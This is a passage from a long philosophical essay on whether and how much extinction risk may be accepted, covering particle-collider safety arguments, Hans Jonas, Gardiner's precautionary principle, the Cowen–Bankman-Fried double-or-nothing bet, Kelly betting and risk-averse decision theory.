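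The argument depends on the policy chosen for comparison. Governments tolerate much larger risks from road traffic, so a limit based on road safety would be far looser. Kent showed that the collider bounds were inconsistent with at least some established policy, which is all he claimed. Anyone defending a looser limit would have to explain why a physics experiment should be allowed to pose a greater risk than a nuclear waste site.

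Some people at Brookhaven and CERN discussed a different standard, the "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is lower than the risk of an asteroid impact large enough to threaten human survival. That risk is very roughly 10<sup>-9</sup> a year. Kent replied that natural dangers do not normally justify adding avoidable ones. Nearly everyone alive will die within 120 years, but an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not excuse those deaths by pointing out that far more people die naturally. Kent's objection seems right for colliders, which do nothing to prevent asteroid impacts, but it would not apply to a technology that reduced the baseline risk.

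### Richard Posner's costs and benefits

Kent's figures leave out the benefits of the research, a criticism he accepted as partly fair. Richard Posner, an American federal appeals judge known for his economic analysis of law, used the Brookhaven collider as one of his main examples in *Catastrophe* (2004). He argued that such risks should be judged by cost-benefit analysis. In outline, this means putting a money value on the loss from extinction, multiplying it by the yearly probability, and comparing the result with the net value of the research.

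Some round figures, chosen here only for illustration, show how much the result depends on the inputs. Suppose each life is worth $5 million and the research is worth $100 million a year more than it costs. The deaths of 6 billion people then amount to a loss of $3 × 10<sup>16</sup>, and the collider breaks even at a yearly risk of

$$\frac{10^{8}}{3 \times 10^{16}} \approx 3 \times 10^{-9}$$

A risk equal to the main bound from the stars, 2 × 10<sup>-9</sup> a year, would just pass, but it would fail if the research were worth half as much. Nobody knows what a better understanding of quarks is worth in dollars, and Kent noted that it might contribute to a discovery that saves a great many lives.

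The treatment of future people matters far more. If all 10<sup>17</sup> of Kent's future lives count at $5 million each, the break-even risk falls to about 2 × 10<sup>-16</sup>. But economists usually discount future costs, often by a few per cent a year. With 100 million births a year and a discount rate of 3%, all future generations together are worth about $1.7 × 10<sup>16</sup>, only about half as much as the people now alive. The break-even risk then stays near 2 × 10<sup>-9</sup>. Discounting therefore changes the answer by a factor of about ten million, and whether lives should be discounted like money is a moral question. (The radiation board required at least as much protection for people in the future as for people today.)

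The figure of $5 million is also doubtful. Economists usually infer such values from what people will pay to avoid small risks to themselves, and those choices may be a poor guide to how much to value preventing everyone's death at once. Still, anyone using cost-benefit analysis has to state these assumptions, which the early safety reports did not do. The analysis also requires an estimate of the probability, and the physicists had supplied only upper bounds and theoretical arguments.

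### The chance that the argument is wrong

In a companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent observed that physicists normally ignore an idea with a 1% chance of being right, but that even a one-in-a-million chance of error is alarming when the risk is global catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) expressed this concern as a formula in *Probing the Improbable*.

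When experts calculate that a disaster has a probability of one in a billion, that figure holds only if their argument is sound. The argument is either sound or flawed, so the full probability has two parts:

$$P(\text{disaster}) = P(\text{disaster} \mid \text{sound})\,P(\text{sound}) + P(\text{disaster} \mid \text{flawed})\,P(\text{flawed})$$

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. Then

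$$10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 1.001 \times 10^{-6}$$

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the experts' figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Making the calculation more precise would not help, since the total would still be about one in a million if the experts had claimed one in a trillion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, put the probability of a black-hole disaster below 10<sup>-40</sup>. By this reasoning, such a figure is almost no guide to the actual risk.

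A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is not especially pessimistic. One statistical study of biomedical papers suggested that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. The bound from the stars takes about 30 steps to derive, and an error rate of only 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. Experts have also made serious mistakes when the stakes were high. In 1954 the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because its designers had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium.

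In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Even if planet-destroying disasters were common in the universe, all observers would live on planets that had escaped them. They corrected for this and still found a risk below 10<sup>-12</sup> a year. But by then RHIC had been running for five years on a safety argument with a gap its reviewers had missed.

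Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the LHC. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths among 6.5 billion people, the chance that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, must be below 1.5 × 10<sup>-7</sup>. Even if the chance of a flaw were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume it was that low without a further argument.

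Their case is weakest here, because a mistake in a safety argument does not by itself make the danger real. If the chance of disaster given a flaw were one in a billion, the total risk in their first example would stay at one in a billion. Jaffe and colleagues had similarly argued that finding a way around the cosmic-ray bounds would not make a dangerous strangelet any more likely, since several independent pieces of theory would also have to fail. Ord and colleagues could answer that the theory is part of the argument in doubt. But their formula doesn't supply the probability of disaster if the argument fails, and nobody has a good method for estimating it.

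Ord and colleagues also considered the familiar objection that such reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. They replied that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. That reply does not apply to colliders, because physicists had described specific ways they might cause a catastrophe. They admitted that their own argument might be flawed too. But even someone 90% sure the argument is flawed should raise a reported risk of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

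### The later safety studies and the courts

A safety case is stronger when it rests on several independent arguments, because they are unlikely to all be wrong. The main study of black holes at the LHC, *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008), uses this approach. Stephen Hawking's theory implies that such a black hole would evaporate almost at once. If it did not, most black holes made by cosmic rays would carry an electric charge and stop inside the Earth or the Sun, so the survival of both is evidence that these black holes are harmless. A stable, neutral black hole could pass straight through the Earth, so Giddings and Mangano examined that case separately.

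The outcome depends on the distance below which gravity becomes unusually strong. If it is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole trapped in the Earth would grow so slowly that the Sun would die first. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars, such as white dwarfs, that astronomers know to be at least a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so at least one of the arguments applies at every possible distance. Where Giddings and Mangano were uncertain, they assumed the fastest growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars.

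*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), CERN's own review, drew on this work and added evidence about strangelets. Dar and colleagues had warned in 1999 that their safety margin would be about 50,000 times smaller for the LHC's heavy-ion collisions. By 2008 RHIC had produced years of data, which matched a model that treats the collisions as a furnace at about 1.6 trillion degrees, far too hot for most strangelets to hold together. The LHC's collisions would be at least as hot, and their nuclear matter would be spread more thinly, so strangelets should be even less likely there. This is good evidence that the LHC is safe, but it came from running RHIC, whose own safety had been in question.

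Ord and colleagues praised the layered argument about black holes but did not think the safety report should be the final assessment. The people assessing the risk were also not very independent, since Mangano worked on both studies and four of the five members of CERN's review group were CERN employees. Kent had wanted acceptable risk limits to be agreed in advance and debated by experts with no stake in the experiment. Ord and colleagues suggested having one team argue that the experiment was dangerous, in opposition to another team assessing the risk. Each more powerful machine also needs a new analysis. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, began one for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy.

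Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii in 2008 to stop American participation in the LHC until its safety was reviewed further. A federal judge dismissed the case that September for lack of jurisdiction, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010. The European Court of Human Rights had refused opponents' request for an emergency order in August 2008. None of these courts decided whether the LHC was safe or how small the risk had to be.

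Both colliders have since run for years without disaster. This is evidence against a large risk, but it cannot show whether the yearly risk is 10<sup>-9</sup> or 10<sup>-15</sup>, because the Earth would almost certainly have survived in either case.

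## Hans Jonas's rule against staking humanity

In the collider debate, Adrian Kent looked for a limit on extinction risk, and Richard Posner wanted to weigh the risk against the value of the research. The philosopher Hans Jonas had rejected both approaches twenty years earlier, holding that nobody may gamble with humanity's existence, whatever the benefit.

Jonas was a German Jew who emigrated after the Nazis took power, fought in the British army's Jewish Brigade and later taught in New York. His book came out in German in 1979, in English in 1984 as *The Imperative of Responsibility* and in Spanish in 1995 as *El principio de responsabilidad*. He thought earlier moral theories dealt mainly with how people treat their contemporaries and offered little guidance on actions whose worst effects might fall centuries later, on people who have no votes or lobby today.

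Jonas's central rule is that "the existence or essence of man as a whole" must never be "made a stake in the hazards of action", as quoted from the English edition in Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*. By "essence" Jonas mostly meant the capacity to take on moral duties, so a technology that left future people contented but incapable of responsibility would break the rule. The rule therefore covers more than extinction and comes close to a ban on existential risk.

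### Why bad forecasts should count for more

Jonas accepted that nobody can reliably forecast the distant effects of a new technology. He feared that people would exploit this uncertainty by picking whichever forecast suited them. He therefore proposed a practical rule that decision-makers should give bad forecasts more weight than good ones when a project could cause an apocalypse. He gave three reasons for this rule, some stronger than others.

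One of Jonas's arguments is that success is like hitting a target, since there are many ways to miss and only one way to hit. Evolution can tolerate countless misses because its steps are small and none of them puts everything at risk. Modern technology takes a few enormous steps and leaves little time to correct them. The point about correction is good, but the comparison with a target is weaker, because an archer with many ways to miss may still rarely miss, and most misses are harmless. For example, a collider can fail in thousands of ways, nearly all of which damage only the machine.

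Jonas also argued that technologies gather momentum. People are free to take the first step, but each step limits what they can do next, so the time for caution is at the beginning. This is a tendency rather than a law. In 1987 governments agreed to cut back the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and later to phase them out, even though industry had relied on them for decades.

Jonas's third reason is that humanity could lose its existing ability to tell good from bad, which anyone who hopes to improve the human condition relies on. He regarded that ability as infinitely valuable and any improvement as finite, so no prospect of improvement could outweigh the danger of losing it. He allowed that people in general misery might reasonably stake what they have on a change, since they have little to lose, but he denied that defenders of utopian technology could use this excuse.

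If the loss is infinite, however, the bad forecast always outweighs the good one and rules out the technology. Jonas accepted this. He told decision-makers to treat a possible catastrophe of this kind as if it were certain, which reverses Descartes's method of treating anything doubtful as false. His main safeguard was that the danger must be serious and well founded rather than a pessimistic fantasy, but he did not say how probable it had to be.

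Jonas also used imagined futures, though for a different purpose from a gamble test. When people picture humanity disfigured, as in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, they learn from their alarm what they value, and may discover a moral principle that nobody had needed before. The future they picture only has to be possible. Jonas called such exercises illustrations rather than proofs, and people cannot use them to determine how large a risk is acceptable.

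### What a leader may stake

Jonas reaches the rule at the end of a longer argument about gambling with other people's interests. He thought that, strictly speaking, people may gamble only with what is theirs. But he saw that nobody could live by that principle, just as nobody could respect a right against every imposed risk. He therefore asked how much of other people's interests one may stake, and for what purpose.

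Jonas held that a person may never stake everything that others have for his own advantage, or even to save his own life. A political leader may sometimes do so for the sake of the people at risk, as when deciding on war when the nation's survival is in question. But the leader may take that gamble only to escape a terrible future, never to win a magnificent one, because people can live without the supreme good but not with the supreme evil. Jonas thought technological progress could not justify such a gamble, since he saw its purpose as improving on what people already have.

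The exception does not extend to humanity as a whole. Jonas thought the gamble of such a war defensible only if the leader knows that there will still be people elsewhere if he loses. A leader may not use any means that could destroy humanity, even to save his nation. He can also presume that his own people would agree to the risk, but nobody can presume that future people would. Even their consent would not have changed Jonas's view, because he believed that humanity has an unconditional duty to exist. An individual may be entitled to risk his own life, and perhaps to end it, but humanity has no right to suicide, so even a unanimous vote of everyone alive could not authorise the gamble.

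Jonas would therefore reject the disease cure. He thought an individual patient may choose a dangerous operation, but that humanity should put up with imperfect palliatives rather than accept a promising cure that might kill everyone.

The Manhattan Project is a harder case for him. If physicists in 1942 had good reason to fear that a bomb might ignite the air, the rule would have forbidden them to build one, even to prevent a German victory. Jonas could avoid this conclusion by arguing that permanent Nazi rule would itself have destroyed the essence of man. But then building the bomb and not building it would both have staked humanity, and the physicists could not have used the rule to choose between them.

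### The newborn child

Jonas still had to explain why humanity has a duty to exist. He could not appeal to rights, because people who do not exist have no claims on anyone, including a right to be conceived. He could not appeal to fair exchange either, because future people can do nothing for us. He found an example of a duty without reciprocity in a parent's responsibility for a newborn. Parents must care for the child even though it has agreed to nothing and owes them nothing.

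He also used the newborn to try to refute the widespread philosophical view that no fact can by itself imply that anyone ought to do anything. One counterexample would be enough, and Jonas thought that anyone who looks at a breathing infant can see that someone must look after it. He thought people could ignore this obligation but not argue it away, and he insisted that it does not depend on pity or love. A physicist who describes the infant as a collection of cells will find no obligation there, but Jonas replied that this description leaves out most of what there is to see.

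Critics can reply that the observer already believes infants matter, so the fact does not establish the duty by itself. But if the example succeeds, it shows that people can owe a great deal to someone who is helpless and completely in their power. Future people are in a similar position, because the present generation can ruin their lives and they cannot retaliate.

Unlike future generations, the newborn already exists. Jonas stressed that parents are responsible for this particular child, whose identity nobody could have predicted. If humanity dies out, there will be no later child whom anyone has failed in a duty. Jonas recognised this gap and said that the duty to one's children and the duty to ensure that there are future generations need different foundations. He based the second duty on metaphysics, arguing that being is better than nothing and that the idea of man requires real people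 to embody it. He admitted that this foundation might not be secure.

Jonas made humanity's duty to continue unconditional because a gloomy enough forecast would cancel a duty that depended on good prospects. During the Hitler years he had often heard desperate emigrant couples say that it was wrong to bring children into such a world. But his example of the newborn does not establish this unconditional duty. Readers who accept the example and reject his metaphysics are left with a strong duty to protect the children who will exist, but no duty to ensure that any do. The model of parental care also does not always favour caution, since parents accept dangerous treatment for a sick child, and later writers have used questions about one's own child to assess AI risk.

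### Pure benefits and the removal of harm

Jonas's distinction between escaping an evil and pursuing a good resembles one that the philosopher Seana Shiffrin drew in a 1999 article on whether parents can wrong a child by creating it. She distinguished removing a harm from providing a pure benefit, which improves a life already going tolerably well. Shiffrin thought that a rescuer may break an unconscious person's arm if that is the only way to save her from something worse, but not to give her an exceptional memory, even if the memory would be worth more to her than an unbroken arm.

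In another of her examples, a rich man wants to share his wealth with the comfortable inhabitants of a nearby island. He cannot land there or speak to them, so he drops gold bars worth $5 million each from a plane, and one breaks a man's arm. The injured man may be glad of the gold, but he still seems to have a complaint, which he would not have if the plane had been dropping medicine in an epidemic.

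Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, applies the distinction to risks imposed on other people. Slightly endangering pedestrians to drive a badly injured person to hospital quickly seems right if the journey has a good chance of preventing chronic pain, but driving the same way to intensify someone's pleasure seems unjustifiable. Knutsson thinks risks are especially hard to justify when the possible harm is great, the people exposed have not consented and the benefit goes to someone else. An extinction gamble usually meets the first two conditions, and it also meets the third for anyone who would die before the benefits arrived.

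This standard is more flexible than Jonas's because it permits some risk to others when the aim is to remove a harm. It is also harder to apply. Knutsson points out that even entertainment may relieve boredom, so fewer benefits are pure than one might think.

Many technologies would both remove harms and provide pure benefits. Suppose the disease cure also makes healthy people cleverer. If pure benefits cannot justify endangering people who have not consented, curing the disease must justify the risk on its own. The gain in intelligence would still be welcome, but it could not help justify the risk.

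It also matters whether the benefits can be separated. Suppose, for illustration, that a purely medical version carries a 0.2% risk of human extinction and the full version carries 1%. Choosing the full version then adds

$$8{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times (0.01 - 0.002) = 64 \text{ million expected deaths}$$

and buys only extra intelligence. On this standard the laboratory should release the medical version or nothing. Jonas would still forbid the medical version, since its 0.2% risk also puts humanity at stake.

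The distinction supports Jonas's treatment of progress but threatens his belief in a duty to continue the species. Nobody waits in misery to be born, so existence is at best a pure benefit to the child, and every life contains some serious harm. Shiffrin concluded that having children is morally more troubling than people usually suppose. Knutsson goes further and doubts that positive value exists at all. He considers the deaths in an extinction disasters for those who die, but sees nothing bad about a planet that remains lifeless afterward. Jonas can resist this conclusion only because the duty he proposed does not depend on benefiting the people who will be born. He described their existence more as a burden we impose on them than as a gift.

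### When every option carries some risk

The main objection to Jonas's rule, as to any absolute prohibition, is that it may forbid everything. Critics have usually directed this objection at strong versions of the precautionary principle, which require restraint rather than merely permit it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that regulation also creates dangers. A ban on nuclear power may lead to more coal burning, and patients may die waiting for new drugs that are slow to be approved. A principle that forbids all such dangers forbids both an activity and a ban on it. Sunstein thought people find the precautionary principle helpful only because they notice some risks and overlook others.

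The philosopher Neil Manson made a similar point about a principle that demands a remedy whenever catastrophe is merely possible. He noted that the remedy might also cause a catastrophe, as banning a technology could if it led to an economic depression and then a world war. Manson compared the principle with Pascal's Wager, which is open to the objection that a different god might punish people who bet on the first one. Jonas had also compared his own rule with the Wager, and thought his rule escaped the usual objections because it simply forbids risking nothingness. But this defense does not help if every choice could result in nothingness.

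Jonas has a partial answer, because he excluded pessimistic fantasies. The chain from a ban to a depression to a world war is probably too speculative to count. But sometimes both options carry a serious and well-founded risk, as Baum thought might be true of cooling the planet. Christian Munthe generalizes this problem in *The Price of Precaution*. Humanity may need geoengineering, AI, synthetic biology or space technology to prevent other disasters, so halting their development may also impose an extreme risk. Munthe concludes that a workable requirement of precaution cannot contain a flat ban on risking certain outcomes.

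Jonas counted passive omission as a kind of action that carries its own guilt, so his defenders cannot easily argue that the rule forbids staking humanity by acting but not leaving it exposed to an existing danger. A better defense would extend his exception for leaders. He justified that exception by saying that people may risk everything to save what they cannot do without, and this reason applies even more strongly when humanity itself is in danger. The rule would then allow staking humanity only to save it, and Baum's imagined AI, which lowers the chance of extinction from 60% to 50%, would be permissible if nothing safer were available.

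The amended rule would require people to choose the option with the lowest risk of extinction. That avoids paralysis, but it has a strange result when the options differ only slightly in risk. Suppose that ending all medical research would lower the risk by one in a trillion. Among 8 billion people, this would prevent 0.008 expected deaths. The rule would still require ending the research, and millions of people would die of diseases that doctors might have learned to treat. Anyone who finds this absurd has accepted that a small enough extinction risk can be worth taking for some other benefit.

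### Stephen Gardiner's narrower rule

The best repair gives up the claim that the worst case always decides. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed it in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), at a time when governments had widely adopted the precautionary principle without agreeing on what it meant. He kept maximin, which ranks options by their worst outcomes, but restricted it to situations that meet three conditions, which he took from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*:

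1. Decision-makers do not know the probabilities of the outcomes, or have good reason to distrust the figures they have.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that they could hardly accept.

Gardiner added that the outcomes must be realistic, which excludes Manson's far-fetched catastrophes. The conditions also deal with most of the other difficulties. When people know the odds, they have no reason to ignore them. When a gain matters greatly, as it does to a dying patient, it may be worth a risk. And when the worst outcome is tolerable, ordinary weighing of harms and benefits is enough.

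The conditions also make the principle much narrower than Jonas's. It does not apply to the disease cure example, which stipulates a 1 in 100 risk and so fails the first condition. This limit is odd, because someone who would refuse a gamble with an unknown risk of extinction would hardly be reassured to learn that the risk was 1 in 100.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) bases precaution on risk aversion instead, which can apply even when people know the exact probabilities and need not mean attending to the worst case alone. How much it changes depends on the weight given to worse outcomes. One common model squares the probability of the better outcome, so a 99% chance of success counts as about 98% and a 1% risk of extinction as about 2%. Under the earlier assumptions about the disease cure, it would cost present people 320 billion years of life if it failed and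 give them 80 billion if it worked. A person who squares the probability in this way would still accept it. The loss and the gain balance only if she treats the 1% risk as though it were 20%:

$$0.2 \times 320 \text{ billion} = 0.8 \times 80 \text{ billion} = 64 \text{ billion years}$$

Ordinary risk aversion therefore does not lead to Jonas's refusal if only people now alive count. Counting future people, or treating extinction as worse than the sum of the deaths, could lead to it.

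*There is no core to precaution* (2009) makes a different objection to Gardiner's project. It uses examples from navigation to describe several precautionary practices, which it argues fit common intuitions better than Gardiner's principle does. It also argues that these practices differ too much to be ranked from weak to strong. That may well be true of precaution in general. But extinction is irreversible, whereas a sailor can usually correct a small error later in the voyage, so Gardiner's conditions may still be useful for decisions that risk extinction.

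### Whether AI meets the conditions

AI seems to meet the first condition fairly well, because researchers' estimates of the chance that it will kill everyone range from well below 1% to above 90%, and there is no accepted method for choosing among them. Still, people can know something about the odds without knowing them precisely. If someone is confident only that the risk is at least 1 in 1,000, that still means at least 8 million expected deaths, which is a strong case for caution even without maximin.

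The third condition is easier, because almost everyone would find the death of all humans unacceptable. Munthe lists some views on which it might be less bad, for example if machines with equally valuable qualities peacefully replaced humanity. Jonas would have rejected that exchange, and the condition concerns what the people at risk could accept. Most of them could not accept being replaced.

Most of the disagreement concerns the second condition. A rich and healthy person might care little about what advanced AI could add to her life. But someone with a fatal illness that AI might help cure lacks an acceptable minimum for the gains to improve on. So does someone in extreme poverty, who could also benefit, since Munthe includes wealth for all among the possible benefits. Pure benefits from AI are therefore compatible with Gardiner's condition, but large harms that only AI could remove would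 undermine it. Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery concerns whether ordinary death is one of those harms.

The answer also depends on the alternatives. If the only choice were between advanced AI and no AI at all, the cautious option would leave much disease and poverty in place, and the second condition would probably fail. But developers could also build narrower medical systems, or proceed more slowly while they study the dangers. If this route removed most of the same harms at much lower risk, the remaining gains from moving faster would be smaller, and more of them would be pure benefits. Gardiner's principle would then favour the slower route without requiring a permanent ban. The main weakness of this argument is that the slower route must guarantee an acceptable minimum, which it would not if pandemics or nuclear war posed a realistic threat of extinction that faster AI progress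 could have prevented.

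## Double or nothing with the whole world

Jonas thought that nobody may stake humanity on a gamble, however large the prize. In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen offered such a gamble to his guest Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who believed nearly the opposite. Bankman-Fried agreed that he was a fairly pure utilitarian in the tradition of Jeremy Bentham, meaning that he judged actions by the total happiness they produce.

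### The bet

The exchange appears in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022), the transcript of Cowen's podcast. Cowen first asked whether a Benthamite should be risk-neutral about social welfare, which means caring only about its expected value. Bankman-Fried said he felt very strongly that the answer was yes. Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing. (Baum had used the same odds in 2014 for his imagined artificial intelligence.)

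Bankman-Fried's main qualification was that he assumed the two Earths could never interact. Otherwise, people from the first might eventually have settled the second anyway, and duplicating the Earth would not double the value. Cowen told him to hold that constant. Bankman-Fried said he also felt compelled to ask how anyone could know that the offer was real, but he agreed to "take the pure hypothetical". He never explicitly said yes, but he answered the rest of the question as if he would play.

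Cowen asked whether playing repeatedly would just lead to nonexistence, and mentioned the St Petersburg paradox, in which a coin game has an infinite expected payout but nearly always pays very little. "Well, not necessarily", Bankman-Fried replied, saying it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

As in Baum's example, each play multiplies the expected value by 1.02, but it also multiplies the chance of survival by 0.51.

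| Plays | Expected value, in Earths | Chance that anything survives | Earths if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 51% | 2 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 3.5% | 32 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 0.12% | 1,024 |
| 50 | 2.69 | 2 × 10<sup>-15</sup> | about 10<sup>15</sup> |

After ten plays the expected value is up 22%, and the chance that anyone is still alive is about one in a thousand. Bankman-Fried was right that a huge success remains possible after any fixed number of plays. But only a player who stops can keep the winnings, and a strict maximiser of expected value never has a reason to stop, because each further play raises it by 2%. Someone who keeps playing indefinitely is certain to lose everything.

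FTX collapsed later that year, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023. Cowen returned to the exchange in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024), after the judge, Lewis Kaplan, reportedly described Bankman-Fried as willing to flip a coin on the survival of life on Earth. Kaplan also said that the customers' money was not Bankman-Fried's to use, which is an objection to his authority to gamble rather than to the odds. We can therefore learn little from the conviction about whether the reasoning in the interview was sound.

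### Whether a second Earth doubles the value

The simplest way to refuse the bet is to deny that two Earths are twice as good as one. The margin is so thin that a small discount is enough. If the second Earth adds a fraction *f* of the first one's value, playing is worthwhile only if

$$0.51 \times (1 + f) > 1, \quad \text{or} \quad f > 0.96$$

So the bet is a bad one if the second Earth is worth even 5% less than the first. Anyone who cares about the sciences and the arts, as Parfit did, might well discount the second Earth by more than that, because its civilisation would presumably rediscover much of what the first knew.

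On the person-affecting view, the second Earth is worth nothing to the people now alive, who would each face a 49% chance of death. In a population of 8 billion, that means about 3.9 billion expected deaths. Bankman-Fried plainly took the impersonal view. Earlier in the interview, Cowen had suggested that getting people to have more children is cheaper than extending existing lives, and Bankman-Fried agreed that this was why life-extension research did not much appeal to him.

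This settles the bet as Cowen stated it, but he could have offered a better prize, such as ten Earths or whatever would make the world twice as valuable by the player's own standards. To refuse every such offer, a player must either believe there is a limit to how valuable the world can be or use a different rule for choosing under risk.

### Kelly betting

Gamblers have a rule, the Kelly criterion, that forbids staking everything on a favourable bet. Named after the physicist John Kelly, it gives the share of their money to stake on each bet in a series so that the money grows as fast as possible in the long run.

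The writer Scott Alexander has applied the rule to dangerous technologies. In his example, you start with $1,000 and can bet once a day, double or nothing, on a coin that you call correctly 75% of the time. Each dollar staked returns $1.50 on average. If you stake everything every day, you will have about $7,600 on average after five days, but there is a 76% chance that you will have nothing. If you stake one dollar a day, you are safe but gain only about $2.50. For a double-or-nothing bet with a chance *p* of winning, the Kelly stake is

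$$2p - 1$$

of what you have, which here is half. Your money then typically grows by about 14% a day, and you can always recover from a loss.

In Cowen's game, *p* is 0.51, so a Kelly bettor would stake 2% of the Earth. But the game only allows a bet of the whole Earth, which a Kelly bettor would refuse unless winning were certain.

Alexander thinks science and technology are excellent bets overall, and that society should accept many of the risks it now avoids. He makes an exception for technologies that could destroy the world, because pursuing one means risking everything. If humanity tries ten technologies like nuclear power, each equally likely to go well or badly, a few people die in accidents and the rest probably live in safety and abundance. But humanity would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving ten technologies that each have an even chance of killing everyone.

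If every dollar matters equally, staking everything still has the highest average return, so the Kelly criterion does not show that expected value is the wrong measure. The Kelly bettor gives up some of that return to avoid ruin. She behaves as though the value of money were its logarithm, so that each doubling is worth the same and losing everything is infinitely bad. Applied to extinction, her rule would forbid taking any risk at all. Alexander thinks people may sometimes take such risks, and points out that the first vaccination had some minute chance of creating a pathogen that killed everyone. But then we cannot use the Kelly rule to decide which extinction risks are small enough to take.

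### Risk-averse decision theory

Risk aversion is a less drastic alternative, because it need not treat any outcome as infinitely bad. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) explains the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk aversion with the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species she sees. She can visit a nature reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected value, 50 against 49, but choosing the first seems quite rational.

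For a gamble with two possible outcomes, Buchak's formula is

$$\text{value} = \text{worse outcome} + R(p) \times (\text{better outcome} - \text{worse outcome})$$

where *p* is the probability of the better outcome and *R* is a function that represents the person's attitude to risk. If *R*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. If *R*(*p*) = *p*<sup>2</sup>, as in the earlier calculation for the disease cure, Cowen's bet is worth only 0.51<sup>2</sup> × 2 = 0.52 Earths. Much milder risk aversion is enough for a refusal. Raising *p* to the power of 1.03 would do for both Cowen's bet and Sheila's.

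However, a person who squares the probability would accept the bet if the chance of success were above about 71%, which allows a risk of extinction as high as 29%. She would also keep playing. At a 75% chance of success, each play multiplies the risk-weighted value by 0.75<sup>2</sup> × 2 = 1.125, so she would rather commit to ten plays than to one, although the chance of surviving all ten is under 6%. This kind of risk aversion is therefore a reason to reject the bet Cowen offered, but it doesn't answer his objection to repeated play.

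### When risk aversion favours extinction

Risk aversion counts against a gamble with extinction only if extinction is the worst thing that could happen. Pettigrew asks what follows if some other outcome is worse. He imagines a donor choosing between a charity that makes human extinction slightly less likely and one that works towards a peaceful end to humanity. The table lists four ways the future could turn out, and its last column shows the weight a moderately risk-averse person would give each. Such a person would value an even chance of seeing 100 new birds about as much as seeing 35 for certain.

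| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-averse weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion happy years | 10<sup>19</sup> | 1 in 100,000 | 3 × 10<sup>-8</sup> |
| Something middling | 10<sup>11</sup> | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10<sup>4</sup> | 1 in 100 | about 1.5% |
| A billion miserable years | –10<sup>19</sup> | 1 in 10 million | 1.5 × 10<sup>-7</sup> |

The long happy future is a hundred times as likely as the long miserable one, so a donation that lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000 has an expected value of about a billion years of extremely happy human life. But the risk-averse donor gives the miserable future about five times as much weight as the happy one. Preventing extinction makes both futures more likely, so she should prefer the charity that hastens extinction.

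Pettigrew found that this result holds whatever the starting probability of extinction, and for larger and smaller donations. But at this level of risk aversion, the ranking reverses if art, knowledge and other goods besides pleasure make the happy future more than 2.5 times as valuable, or if the charities spend part of the money on improving whatever future there is.

Pettigrew also argues that the conclusion may apply to donors who are not risk-averse themselves. Suppose the leader of eight roped climbers must decide, without consulting them, whether to attempt a dangerous section where a fall would injure everyone. Five would want to go on and three would not. He thinks she should turn back, because someone who puts others at risk should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Most people are fairly risk-averse, and future people probably will be too. Pettigrew does not recommend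 hastening extinction, and he is unsure which of the assumptions to give up.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) reply in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* that a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent better explains the climbing case. That duty would also explain why a surgeon may perform a risky operation on a consenting patient without knowing how the patient feels about risk in general.

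They also doubt that anyone can defer to the risk attitudes of future people, since our choices affect who those people will be. In their example, a woman could have a child in her turbulent twenties who would grow up cautious and have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life. Or she could wait until her thirties and have a different child, who would grow up to love risk and be certain to have a merely satisfactory life. Whichever child she has, that child's attitude to risk would favour the other choice, so if she defers to it, she will have chosen wrongly.

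Their most practical objection is that hastening extinction is a poor way to prevent a miserable future. Reducing the danger of permanent totalitarianism, for example, would make a miserable future less likely and a better one more likely. If this reduced the chance of misery by as much as extinction would, everyone should prefer it, whatever their attitude to risk. There is also no realistic way to end humanity peacefully. The likely means are war, engineered disease or uncontrolled AI, which could leave survivors in the conditions that the risk-averse donor fears.

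This is a good reason not to act on Pettigrew's argument, but it doesn't refute all of it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh concede that early extinction might be better than late extinction if those were the only options. So anyone who uses risk aversion to argue against a dangerous technology also has to consider whether a future without that technology could be worse than extinction.

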